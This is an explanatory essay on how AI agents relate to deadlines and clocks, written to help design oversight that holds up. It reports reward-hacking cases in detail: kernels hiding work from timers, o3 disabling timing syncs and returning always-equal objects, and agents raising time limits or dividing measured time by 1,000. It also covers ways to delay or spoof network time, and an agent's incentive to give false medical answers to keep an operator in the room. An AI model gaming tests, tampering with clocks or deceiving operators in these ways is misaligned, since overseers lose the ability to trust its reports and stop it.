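Many programming tasks use a timer to give faster programs higher scores. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write fast kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Each kernel's reward was the running time of a reference program divided by the kernel's running time. The tasks and timer came from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems.

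A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions at once, but KernelBench's timer stopped when the main queue finished, even if others were still running. In the initial training, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) put work into additional queues. As a result, the programs appeared 18 times faster overall.

If the reference program and a new program both take 10 milliseconds, but the timer registers only 0.5 milliseconds of the new one, the reward is 20 instead of the correct 1. If the 18-fold figure is an average over all 250 programs, and the programs that didn't exploit the timer were about as fast as the reference, the 82 that did must have looked about fifty times faster than they were, on average.

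This is the clearest evidence that training on a timer's reading can teach a system to exploit differences between the reading and the actual elapsed time, because the reading was part of the training reward. It doesn't show that the model understood those differences. Training reinforces whatever code scores well, so the model could have learned that extra queues bring high rewards without connecting them to the timer.

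Some programs postponed the work without tampering with the timer's queue. They returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the grader checked the result, after the timer had stopped. Users on GitHub spotted this exploit. Other programs shrank the problem or reused earlier results, so they finished sooner by doing less than the task required. A more accurate clock would not prevent any of this. The grader also has to check which work falls inside the timed interval and whether the program has done all of it.

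Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt was not enough to stop the use of extra queues. They made the timer wait for every queue, and checked that a program had returned a real result before they stopped the clock. When a reward jumped, a second model inspected the code and compared it with the three most similar known exploits. They also repeated unusually fast measurements on another processor of the same type. Repeating a measurement guards against random variation, but a program that hides work from the timer on one processor will probably hide it on another.

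They also limited each result's effect on training by expressing its reward as a number of standard deviations from the average and cutting it off at 1.5. An apparent fifty-fold speed-up then counts no more than a result 1.5 standard deviations above the average. They justify the cut-off by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, but this confuses speed-ups with standard deviations. An exploit can also still earn the highest reward available, so the cut-off slows the learning of exploits without removing the incentive to learn them.

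With these measures in place, the model's kernels were on average 3.12 times as fast as the reference programs, with a median of 1.42. The researchers changed several parts of the training at once, so the timer may not explain the whole drop from 18.

### What o3 did in timed tests

Finished models have exploited timers too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, by the model-evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one test, o3 had to write a fast kernel for a graphics processor. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already calculated. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the grader could not measure the real running time.

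Only the second of these changes affected how time was measured. In another run, o3's program returned an object that counted as equal to anything the grader compared it with. The program took almost no time because it did almost no work, and the timer recorded that time correctly. A count of reward hacking on a speed task can therefore be much higher than the number of runs where an agent interfered with the clock.

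METR found reward hacking of any kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. One possible reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR connected the model to them differently. The true rates may be higher, because when METR compared its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases the other caught.

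In at least some of these runs, the model probably did not misunderstand what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also found that, on a task that asks for a faster training script, telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. Even when the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack the reward in 14 of 20 attempts.

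A participant in an AI safety course later repeated the training-script task in a one-week project. The script has to produce nearly the same model as a reference script in less time, and an agent can cheat by copying the reference model and skipping the training. A language model judge marked all ten of o3's runs as reward hacking. Explicitly telling o3 not to copy the reference model had no effect. Adding that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification reduced the number of runs marked as reward hacking to three in ten.

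A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although it comes from one task and one automated judge. The participant suspected that o3 treated the task as a game. But rewriting the prompt as a colleague's everyday request brought the cheating back, perhaps because the request still looked artificial. The threat of disqualification may also have worked as a penalty, like the inspector in the previous section who takes away a caught agent's whole reward. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It replicates o3's reward hacking on a timed task, but not its interference with a timer, since copying a model does not alter the clock.

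METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so an exploit there is evidence of habits the model acquired in training, where high scores probably did bring reward. A model might exploit a timer because it values the score, or because it has learned to write such exploits whenever a grader is present. This makes it hard to apply the earlier calculations of what a longer deadline is worth to an agent.

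METR's human testers could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. On rare occasions, a tester did not start the clock on time. This was a simpler way to gain time that the models lacked, so the comparison may make the human testers look slightly better than they should.

### A limit that no honest program could meet

In an experiment from a Harvard course on AI safety, agents had to write a program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. They could read and edit every file in the workspace, including the tests and the limit. The students used two achievable limits and two that no honest program could meet, 0.1 milliseconds and a shorter one. They combined each limit with a threat of replacement, a threat of reduced autonomy or no threat, and either included or left out an explicit ban on changing the tests or the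 limit. They ran each of the 24 combinations once with each of four models.

Agents tried to exploit the test in 34 of the 48 runs where the limit was impossible to meet, and in none where it was achievable. The students then removed dramatic language and hints from the prompts, added a stricter version of the ban, and ran 36 combinations per model.

| Model | Exploits in 24 runs, original prompts | Exploits the agent acknowledged as dishonest | Did it change the time limit? | Exploits in 36 runs, revised prompts |
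|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 8 | In some runs | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 9 | In some runs | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 7 | Never | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 0 | Every time | 5 |

(The third and fourth columns refer to the original prompts.)

GPT-5 mini accounted for 12 of the 34 exploits and never changed the limit, so agents raised the limit in at most 22 runs. In other runs, they stored the sorted lists in advance, returned an object that passed every comparison, or delayed the sorting until after the timed part.

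In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro also replaced the timing function with one that divided the measured time by 1,000. In the notation of the previous section, this clock shows d(t) = t/1000, so a program could run for 100 milliseconds and still pass a limit of 0.1 milliseconds. In its notes, the agent called the change deceptive and a last resort.

Raising an impossible limit is more ambiguous than falsifying a clock. Agents often wrote that the limit must be an error and that they were repairing the test. In a later run, Claude Opus 4 suggested that a limit of 0.01 milliseconds might have been meant to be 1 or 10. A competent programmer might suspect the same, but would normally tell the test's owner before changing the limit. An attempt to fix an error also doesn't explain every run, because all four models sometimes exploited the test after the prompt had explicitly forbidden it.

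The ambiguity makes such edits hard to police. The students used GPT-5 mini to check other agents' work for suspicious behaviour. When given only the code changes, it often accepted a raised limit as a bug fix. When it could also read the agent's reasoning, it caught these cases but falsely flagged agents that had considered an exploit and then submitted an honest program.

Exploits fell from 34 in 96 runs to 24 in 144 runs under the revised prompts. Claude Opus 4 accounts for most of the fall, which suggests that the original wording had encouraged its exploits. Smaller differences, such as Llama 4 Maverick's rise from two to five, may be due to chance because there was only one run per combination.

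Finding no exploits at the achievable limits is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every run had the same independent chance of an exploit, 48 runs without one would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Agents also had little to gain from an exploit at those limits, since the programming language's built-in sorting function was fast enough to meet them.

*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models exploit the evaluation on GSO, a set of hard, realistic tasks in speeding up code, and that models can do this even when a task is possible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some of which did not involve coding, and found that all the models exploited flaws in the task specifications. Neither result is specific to timers, but together they suggest that an agent will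 interfere with a time limit when that is the easiest way to succeed. An impossible limit is the most obvious example, but the same can be true of a limit that the agent could meet.

### How to test the theory of deadlines

None of these systems is known to have had a goal that ends at a deadline, and none of the experiments gave an agent a rolling horizon. Most of the time limits applied to the speed of a program the agent had written. Only the AI Scientist's limit restricted how long the agent's own experiments could run.

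The closest case to an objective with a time window is a 2002 experiment, recounted by Dharna and colleagues, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit with a steady output signal. The score depended on a 2-millisecond sample of the output. Some high-scoring circuits were in effect radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers. Their output was steady enough during the sample, but the researchers found on closer examination that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The algorithm had selected circuits only for their behavior within the sample. A circuit has no preferences about its future, though, so the case is not evidence about whether an agent would extend the window.

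In the modern cases, the agents made the measured time shorter or the allowed time longer, as their incentives would predict. But a general habit of exploiting graders would produce the same changes. One could separate the two explanations by varying how much extra time is worth.

Researchers could train agents on the waiting problem and on the steady job that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, both with a deadline at step 5. Rewards would count until five steps had actually passed for some agents, and until the clock showed more than 5 for others. The clock would be wrong in some episodes, as in the training method from the previous section. The researchers would then let each agent slow the clock by one step, in exchange for reward penalties it had not encountered in training.

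Based on the earlier figures, an agent whose goal depends on the clock's reading should give up as much as 0.024 to slow the clock in the waiting problem, and as much as 0.5 in the steady job. An agent whose goal depends on elapsed time should give up nothing. If agents slow the clock about equally often no matter how much they must give up, habit is the better explanation.

Researchers could test the argument about rolling horizons with De Asis and colleagues' method of predicting reward over a fixed window. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward is a naive rolling-horizon agent, and in the waiting problem it should never collect the reward.

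Testing self-modification requires an agent that foresees this delay. The researchers could train a separate agent to act at step 1, rewarding it for what it actually collects within its window, and leave the naive agent in charge from step 2 onward. The separate agent could stop at once, wait, or give up some reward to fix in advance when the naive agent will stop.

By the earlier calculations, the chooser should give up as much as 0.17 for the option if H = 2 and as much as 0.41 if H = 10. Agents with a fixed deadline or a discount should give up nothing for it.

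If the choosers accepted these losses and the other agents accepted none, the result would support the claim that foresight and a moving window together give an agent a motive to bind its later self. If the agents with deadlines or discounts also accepted losses, something other than time-inconsistency would be driving the choice. Neither result would show that an agent would discover self-modification on its own, because the researchers would be offering it as an option.

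The researchers could run a version with fewer resources by telling a language model, in its prompt, to count only the points from the next two rounds. That would test whether the model follows an instruction about time, which is different from having a goal with that horizon. They would also need to show some models the current round number and withhold it from others, because a model that misses a deadline may not have known which round it was. With 100 runs at each price, they could estimate a tampering rate of around 25% to within about nine percentage points.

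## Which measure of time a deadline should use

A one-hour limit can mean an hour of someone's day, an hour's worth of computation, or the time until an event that people expect within the hour. These measures agree as long as one system runs at a steady speed without interruption, but they give different deadlines when somebody pauses the system, speeds it up or runs several copies of it, as people routinely do with software.

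A time reference is the quantity a designer uses to state a deadline. The main candidates differ in what they measure, who can influence them and what kind of uncertainty they leave the agent with.

| Time reference | What it measures | Who can influence it | What the agent may be unsure of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own steps | How many times it has acted | Whoever defines a step or restores an old copy | Very little, unless someone has restarted it |
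| Computation or tokens | Resources used | Whoever runs the meter, or anyone who finds unmetered computing | How much its copies and tools have used |
| Device clock | Time since someone last set it | Anyone with control of the device, often including the agent | Drift and earlier changes |
| Network time | A server's clock, plus an estimate of the delay | The server's operator and anyone on the network path | Delays and dishonest servers |
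| Radioactive decay | Events that occur at a known average rate | Anyone who can reach the detector or its wiring | Random variation and interference |
| Several distant clocks | The time on which most of them agree | Anyone who controls enough clocks, or the link to them | Which clocks are faulty |
| Outside event | Whether something has happened | Anyone who can cause, prevent or hide it | When it will come, or whether it has |

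### A paused, faster and copied task

Suppose a system starts a one-hour task at noon and takes one step per second, so the task needs 3,600 steps. At 12:30, with 1,800 steps left, the owner pauses it for eight hours and moves it to hardware that runs it ten times as fast. At 8:30 pm, five copies resume from the point where the original stopped. The table shows the total work, in hours at the original speed, that each measure of time would still allow. The first three columns of figures apply one change at a time.

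| Time reference | Pause only | Faster only | Copies only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, with a separate count for each copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Computation, from one shared budget | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Device clock or decay counter that stops during the pause | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Device clock or decay counter that keeps running, network time, distant clocks | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
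| Outside event half an hour after the change | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

After all three changes, copies that each count their own steps finish at 8:33 pm, while copies that share a budget use it up in 36 seconds. With a timer that stopped during the pause, the copies run until 9 pm and do 25 hours' work. If the deadline is an event that never comes, they keep doing 50 hours' work every hour.

The owner most likely wanted the remaining half hour of work and no more, which only the shared budget gives. But perhaps the owner chose one hour because somebody would be watching until 1 pm. In that case the system should do nothing at 8:30 pm until somebody comes back. A clock that kept running during the pause gives this result, but only because the pause outlasted the deadline. Without the pause, that clock would let five fast copies do 25 hours' work between 12:30 and 1 pm. A designer who cares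 about both the amount of work and when it happens therefore needs a limit on each.

### Steps and computation

Lattimore and Hutter's model numbers time by the agent's steps, so a step count fits the theory of deadlines most directly. It also leaves the agent little doubt about whether time remains, which matters because an agent with a plain deadline acts on even a tiny chance that it does. But a step has no fixed size. It may be a single word or a command that starts a week-long program. Copying the agent may also set the count back. If the owner launches the five copies from the file saved at noon, each has 3,600 steps left instead of 1,800.

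Limits on computation account for the size of a step, but the unit still matters. A limit of half a processor-hour allows ten times as much work on a processor ten times as fast, while a limit on operations allows the same amount on both. Tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, are easy to count, but a program the model starts may run for hours without using any.

A shared budget also needs a way to keep copies from using the same steps twice. If two copies each see 100 steps left and use them all, they take 200 in total. A central counter can prevent this by dividing the remaining steps among the copies in advance. With 1,800 steps left, it gives each of the five copies 360, and a copy that loses contact with the counter stops when its share runs out.

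A deadline measured in steps or computation doesn't limit how long the agent can wait. Suppose the reward in the waiting problem rises each day, and the agent can sleep without using steps. An agent with five steps left can sleep for a year before it collects the reward, but it would do better to sleep for two. Like an agent without a deadline, it has no best time to stop.

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests finding a process inside the model that correlates with real time and building it into the utility function. This needs no outside clock, but the correlation holds only while the model runs at the same speed as when the correlation was measured. On hardware ten times faster, a process that used to take an hour takes six minutes.

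### Device clocks and network time

A computer's clock usually relies on a quartz crystal, whose rate is slightly wrong. An error of 50 parts per million, which is realistic for ordinary hardware, adds up to 0.18 seconds in an hour, 4.3 seconds in a day and 26 minutes in a year. This drift is irrelevant to a one-hour task unless the clock was already wrong, but it matters if the deadline is a year away and nobody corrects the clock.

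Most computers correct their clocks over the network. According to the IETF Journal's *A New Security Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol*, the early protocols for this had little security because the time of day is not secret, checking where a message came from adds a delay that makes the time less accurate, and engineers thought attacks on clocks unlikely. By 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, was treating such attacks as a serious concern. Mizrahi's *Time Protocol Security Requirements* (2014) lists threats including replayed messages, delayed messages and fraudulent satellite signals.

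IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, a 2020 standard, lets a device check that a reply came from the right server and that nobody has altered it. An attacker may break the secure connection in the hope that the device will go back to unprotected time, so the standard says that software should not go back to it without explicit action by the user. That advice assumes that the user wants the correct time. If an AI agent administers the device, it may be able to take that action itself, so the owner has to keep the setting out of its reach.

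Checking the signature on a time server's reply does not reveal whether someone delayed it. A device estimates the time by assuming that its request and the server's reply took equally long to travel. Suppose the request arrives instantly, the server stamps its reply 12:00, and someone holds the reply back for two minutes. The device measures a two-minute round trip, assumes the reply took one minute, and sets its clock to 12:01 when the time is 12:02, even though the signature is valid.

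If the server's clock is right, a device that sets its clock from the server's reply is wrong by at most half the round trip. Rejecting any reply that takes more than a second limits the error to half a second. But the device measures that second with its own clock, so an agent that can slow this clock to a tenth of its normal speed can hold a reply for nearly ten seconds before the device rejects it. The agent can also block every reply, which leaves the device to rely on a clock that the agent controls. According to the IETF standard, using several network paths helps if the attacker controls only some of them. An agent that runs the device may control all of them.

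Delays remain a practical problem in more precise systems too. In *Feasible Time Delay Attacks Against the Precision Time Protocol*, Finkenzeller, Wakim and colleagues (2022) found that available protocols were still vulnerable to delay attacks, despite years of proposals for additional security.

Delaying authentic messages can also change an AI agent's decisions when the messages have nothing to do with time. In *ChronosAttack*, Vashagh (2026) gave language models three tool replies and asked them to choose a backup provider. The attack delayed one reply by 136 milliseconds, so that it arrived last instead of first. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the attacker's preferred provider in 25 of 30 runs with the delay and in none without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash did the opposite, choosing that provider in two runs with the delay and 30 without it. Some models also changed their choice when all the replies arrived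 together but were listed in a different order.

When the system waited for all the replies and presented them in a fixed order, GPT-5.6 Sol went back to never choosing the attacker's provider. But Vashagh tested only two decisions, and waiting for every reply is risky if one of them might be an order to stop. Anyone who delays a single message can hold up the decision, so the waiting period needs its own time limit.

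### Signed public time and randomness

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental protocol that aims to give approximate time even to a device that has no estimate of it. The device sends a random number, or nonce, with its request, and the server's signature covers a value derived from that request. This proves that the server replied after it received the request, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one (IETF, *Roughtime*, March 2026 draft). The reply also includes a radius that shows how uncertain the server's time is (IETF, *Roughtime*, earlier draft, 2025).

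The signatures also help to expose dishonest servers. A device can build its request to a second server from the first server's reply, which proves that the second reply came later. If the second server signs a time that is earlier by more than the two radii allow, the pair of replies is evidence that at least one server was wrong, and anyone can check it later.

Signed time can prove that a deadline has passed, but not that it hasn't. If the deadline is 1 pm, a reply stamped 1:05 shows that it is now at least about 1:05, provided the server is honest. A reply stamped 12:55 shows only that 12:55 has passed, because the agent may have received it hours ago. Public randomness services, which publish a signed, unpredictable number at regular intervals, have the same limitation. Anyone who knows the 1 pm number must have learned it after its release, but an agent that has seen the number can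 pretend it hasn't.

An owner can avoid this problem by requiring proof that the agent may continue, instead of waiting for proof that time is up. Suppose a small program that the agent cannot alter releases 300 steps at a time. Before each release, it picks a new nonce and asks for a signed reply stamped no later than 1 pm. The agent could hold back a reply stamped 12:59 until the evening, but it would gain only one more batch, because the next reply would carry the evening's time. The agent can therefore take at most 300 steps after the deadline, even if it controls the network and the device clock.

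The agent can show that work existed before a deadline by using a digital fingerprint of the work as its nonce. A reply stamped 12:58 then proves that the work was finished by about 12:58. An overseer who accepts only work with such a reply doesn't need to trust any clock near the agent.

### Decay counters and distant clocks

Radioactive decay is random, so a counter can only estimate the time. If a detector records 100 decays per second on average, it should record 360,000 in an hour, with a standard deviation of 600, which is about six seconds' worth. At one decay per second, the standard deviation over an hour is a minute, so a stronger source makes a more precise clock. An agent with access to the equipment can slow the count by putting a shield in front of the detector, or speed it up by putting a second source beside it.

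If the owner switches the detector off during the eight-hour pause, the count stops too. A source that fades quickly avoids this problem. If its half-life is six hours, about 37% of its noon activity remains at 8:30 pm, so a fresh measurement shows that eight and a half hours have passed. Copying is harder to deal with, because local hardware sets a deadline only for its own machine. A program can move to a machine with no detector, where it must either stop or run without a time limit.

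If a system compares distant clocks, an agent has to interfere in several places at once to manipulate the time. Rozen-Schiff (2024), in *NTP Extention with Khronos*, notes that an attacker can shift a device's clock by interfering with its messages or by taking over the servers. Authentication helps only against interference with messages, but a device that consults many independent servers can tolerate a few bad ones.

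Suppose a device reads five clocks and uses the middle value. Two of the clocks are faulty, and the other three show times between 1:00:00 and 1:00:02. If both faulty clocks are slow, the middle value is the earliest correct reading, and if both are fast, it is the latest. In general, the middle value stays within the range of the correct readings as long as more than half of the clocks are correct.

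Five copies that have to stop together need more than this, because a faulty clock may show different times to different computers. For example, three computers might each adjust their clocks to the middle of the three readings. The first shows 1:00 and the second shows 2:00. The third is faulty and shows midday to the first computer but 3:00 to the second. The first sees midday, 1:00 and 2:00, so it stays at 1:00. The second sees 1:00, 2:00 and 3:00, so it stays at 2:00, and the two never agree. By a standard result in distributed computing, a group of clocks can stay synchronised despite such faults, without special cryptography, only if more than two-thirds of them are correct. Four clocks can therefore tolerate one faulty clock, and seven can tolerate two.

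These guarantees apply only if the number of faults stays within a limit. If one company runs all seven servers, or the agent controls the only cable to them, a single intrusion can affect every reading.

### Order without duration

For some purposes, the copies need only a reliable order of events. Leslie Lamport introduced logical clocks for this in 1978. Each program keeps a counter and adds one at every event. It attaches the counter's value to each message it sends, and a program that receives a message raises its own counter above that value if necessary. An event that could have influenced another therefore always has the smaller number.

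Suppose the owner sends a stop order numbered 40 to a copy whose counter stands at 25. The counter jumps to 41 when the order arrives, so if the copy's log contains a payment numbered 43, the copy made that payment after receiving the order. The payment may have come a second or a week later, since the counter doesn't measure duration. A smaller number also doesn't prove that an event came first, because two copies that never exchange messages can count at very different speeds.

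A logical clock can therefore help enforce a shared budget or establish whether a copy disobeyed, but it cannot define an hour. It also depends on an accurate log. An agent that writes its own log can falsely give the payment a number below 41, so the bank or another outside party should keep a record too.

### An outside event: the boxed agent

A task can end with an event such as the close of a market or the owner's approval of a report. An agent may be able to delay the owner's approval, for example by leaving errors in the report, and so gain more time. The agent cannot delay an event like sunset, but sunset has no connection with the reasons for wanting the agent to stop.

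*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses an event that does have such a connection, the moment when the agent's influence can first reach the outside world. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the agent tries to maximize only the rewards in the current episode.

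If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. In a 100-step episode with a reward of 0.5 per step, opening the door after 40 steps leaves the agent with 20 instead of 50. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again. A separate time limit keeps an episode from lasting forever.

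The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the episode's rewards are final. A plan to take over a company or a country might succeed, but it can't raise any reward the agent cares about, so the agent has no motive to attempt it. This holds however capable the agent is, whereas a one-hour deadline helps only if the agent needs more than an hour to do harm.

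This arrangement also handles pauses, faster hardware and copies well. A pause uses no steps, although the separate time limit may end the episode. Faster hardware gives the agent more computation per step, but the agent must still wait for the operator's reply before the next step. A copy inside the room doesn't increase the number of rewards, and the agent can't send a copy outside while the door is shut.

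#### What the result assumes

An intelligent agent might still wrongly suppose that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator gave. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later altered the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, experience alone can't rule out this dangerous idea, as with a clock that has never been wrong.

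Cohen and colleagues design the agent to prefer models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each additional unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01, five additional units reduce the initial weight by a factor of ten billion. A model in which events outside the room influence the reward during the episode has to keep track of those events as well as the room. Cohen and colleagues assume that this always takes more memory than an accurate model needs.

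The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that the agent considers.
- Accurate models of the dangerous kind do need more memory.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is shut.

Under these conditions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. A separate proof shows that the agent also eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor.

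The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) found that good solutions to ten simulated control tasks generally used wider neural networks for larger tasks. The smallest task had two variables and a network 20 units wide, and the hardest had 24 variables and a network 1,600 units wide. They present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable. A proper test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

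The guarantee also concerns the long run. For the period before the agent has settled on a harmless model, Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The agent should learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, and the human mentor can demonstrate this early on. The agent should take much longer to learn enough about a world it never observes directly to make elaborate plans there.

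Their design for the room puts the operator in a glass box surrounded by two near-vacuums, two layers of concrete and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They say a nation or a large company could afford to build it. An agent that browses the web or books a trip affects the outside world with its first action, so its episodes can't be sealed.

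#### The agent's interest in the door

If opening the door ends the rewards, the agent has an incentive to keep it shut. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of the proposal, imagines an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the agent truthfully answers yes, the operator will leave and the agent will get nothing for the remaining steps. With 60 steps left at a reward of 0.5 each, a false "no" is worth 30 to the agent. The reply in the discussion, which concedes the point, is that the agent can be relied on only for tasks that an operator can reward without leaving. An owner would therefore have to keep operators from asking the agent urgent questions.

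Rewarding the agent for the steps it misses would weaken the incentive. If each missed step gave a reward of 0.5, an agent that expected 0.5 per step from continuing would be indifferent to whether the operator left. But an agent that expected only 0.3 would want the operator to leave, and might say something alarming to make that happen. The designer would have to predict the agent's reward accurately to avoid giving it an incentive to make the operator stay or leave.

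The 2021 paper also describes a version in which two agents argue for opposite answers to a question. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so an agent losing the argument can't improve its result by driving the operator out.

### Stopping at the first limit

The sealed room already combines three limits. The episode ends as soon as the steps run out, the door opens or the time limit arrives. If a slow operator would complete only 60 of the 100 steps before the time limit, the agent could gain up to 40 more rewards by slowing the clock. It could not gain more than that, because the episode would still end at step 100.

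The same reasoning applies to any rule that stops an agent at whichever limit comes first. By defeating the first limit, the agent gains only the reward it can earn before the second one stops it. An agent that earns 0.5 per step would gain 5 from stopping the clock if its step budget ran out ten steps after the clock limit, and 500 if it ran out a thousand steps after. Designers should therefore set the limits close together and protect the earliest one best.

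In the one-hour task, the owner could combine a shared budget of 3,600 steps with a signed clock limit of 1 pm. At 8:30 pm the copies are not allowed to do anything, because the clock limit has passed. If the owner returns and moves the clock limit to 9 pm, the copies have only half an hour's work left in the budget, which they finish in 36 seconds. The owner probably wanted this result, which neither limit would have produced alone.

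Stopping the agent when any one of several limits triggers also makes it more likely that the task stops too early. Suppose each of three limits has a 1% chance of failing to trigger and a 1% chance of triggering too soon, and these faults are independent. The chance that all three fail to trigger is one in a million, but the chance that at least one triggers too soon is about 3%. If the agent stops only when at least two limits trigger, each kind of error has about a 0.03% chance. Stopping at the first trigger is better for an agent that could do serious damage by running late. Requiring two may suit a task that is harmless to continue and expensive to interrupt, such as a long scientific simulation.

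Combined limits can easily end up depending on the same clock. If a clock limit, a scheduled message from the owner and a log of recent activity all rely on the same system clock, one change to that clock defeats all three. Including a budget of steps is useful partly because it doesn't depend on a clock.

Many systems stop after an hour without a message from the user, and each new message restarts the hour. An agent under this rule can keep itself running by asking the user a question before each hour runs out. A separate limit on total running time, which replies do not reset, prevents this.

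### A better clock or a better goal

Secure clocks and independent meters give an overseer better evidence. For instance, a timer outside the agent's reach would have stopped the agent that divided the measured time by 1,000. But if an agent's goal measures time by the clock reading, these safeguards only make tampering harder. The agent would still gain as much by altering the reading, and a more capable agent may find a way to do it that its designers overlooked.

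If a goal counts elapsed time, the agent gains nothing by altering the clock. But outsiders may still have reasons to alter it, and the agent may run past its deadline because it is mistaken about the time. The owner also can't inspect a trained system's goal well enough to be sure that it counts elapsed time. For these reasons, the owner still needs an independent way to stop the agent.

The two aims can conflict, because training a system to care about elapsed time requires some wrong clocks, as described earlier. When people start to use the system, developers should give the overseer the most secure clock available.

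A goal that counts elapsed time doesn't limit how fast an agent works or how many copies of itself it runs. A designer who also wants to limit the amount of work has to make the goal count the total computation done by the agent and everything it builds. If the goal counted only the computation recorded by a meter, the agent would gain by finding computing power that the meter misses, just as an agent whose goal depends on a clock reading gains by stopping the clock.
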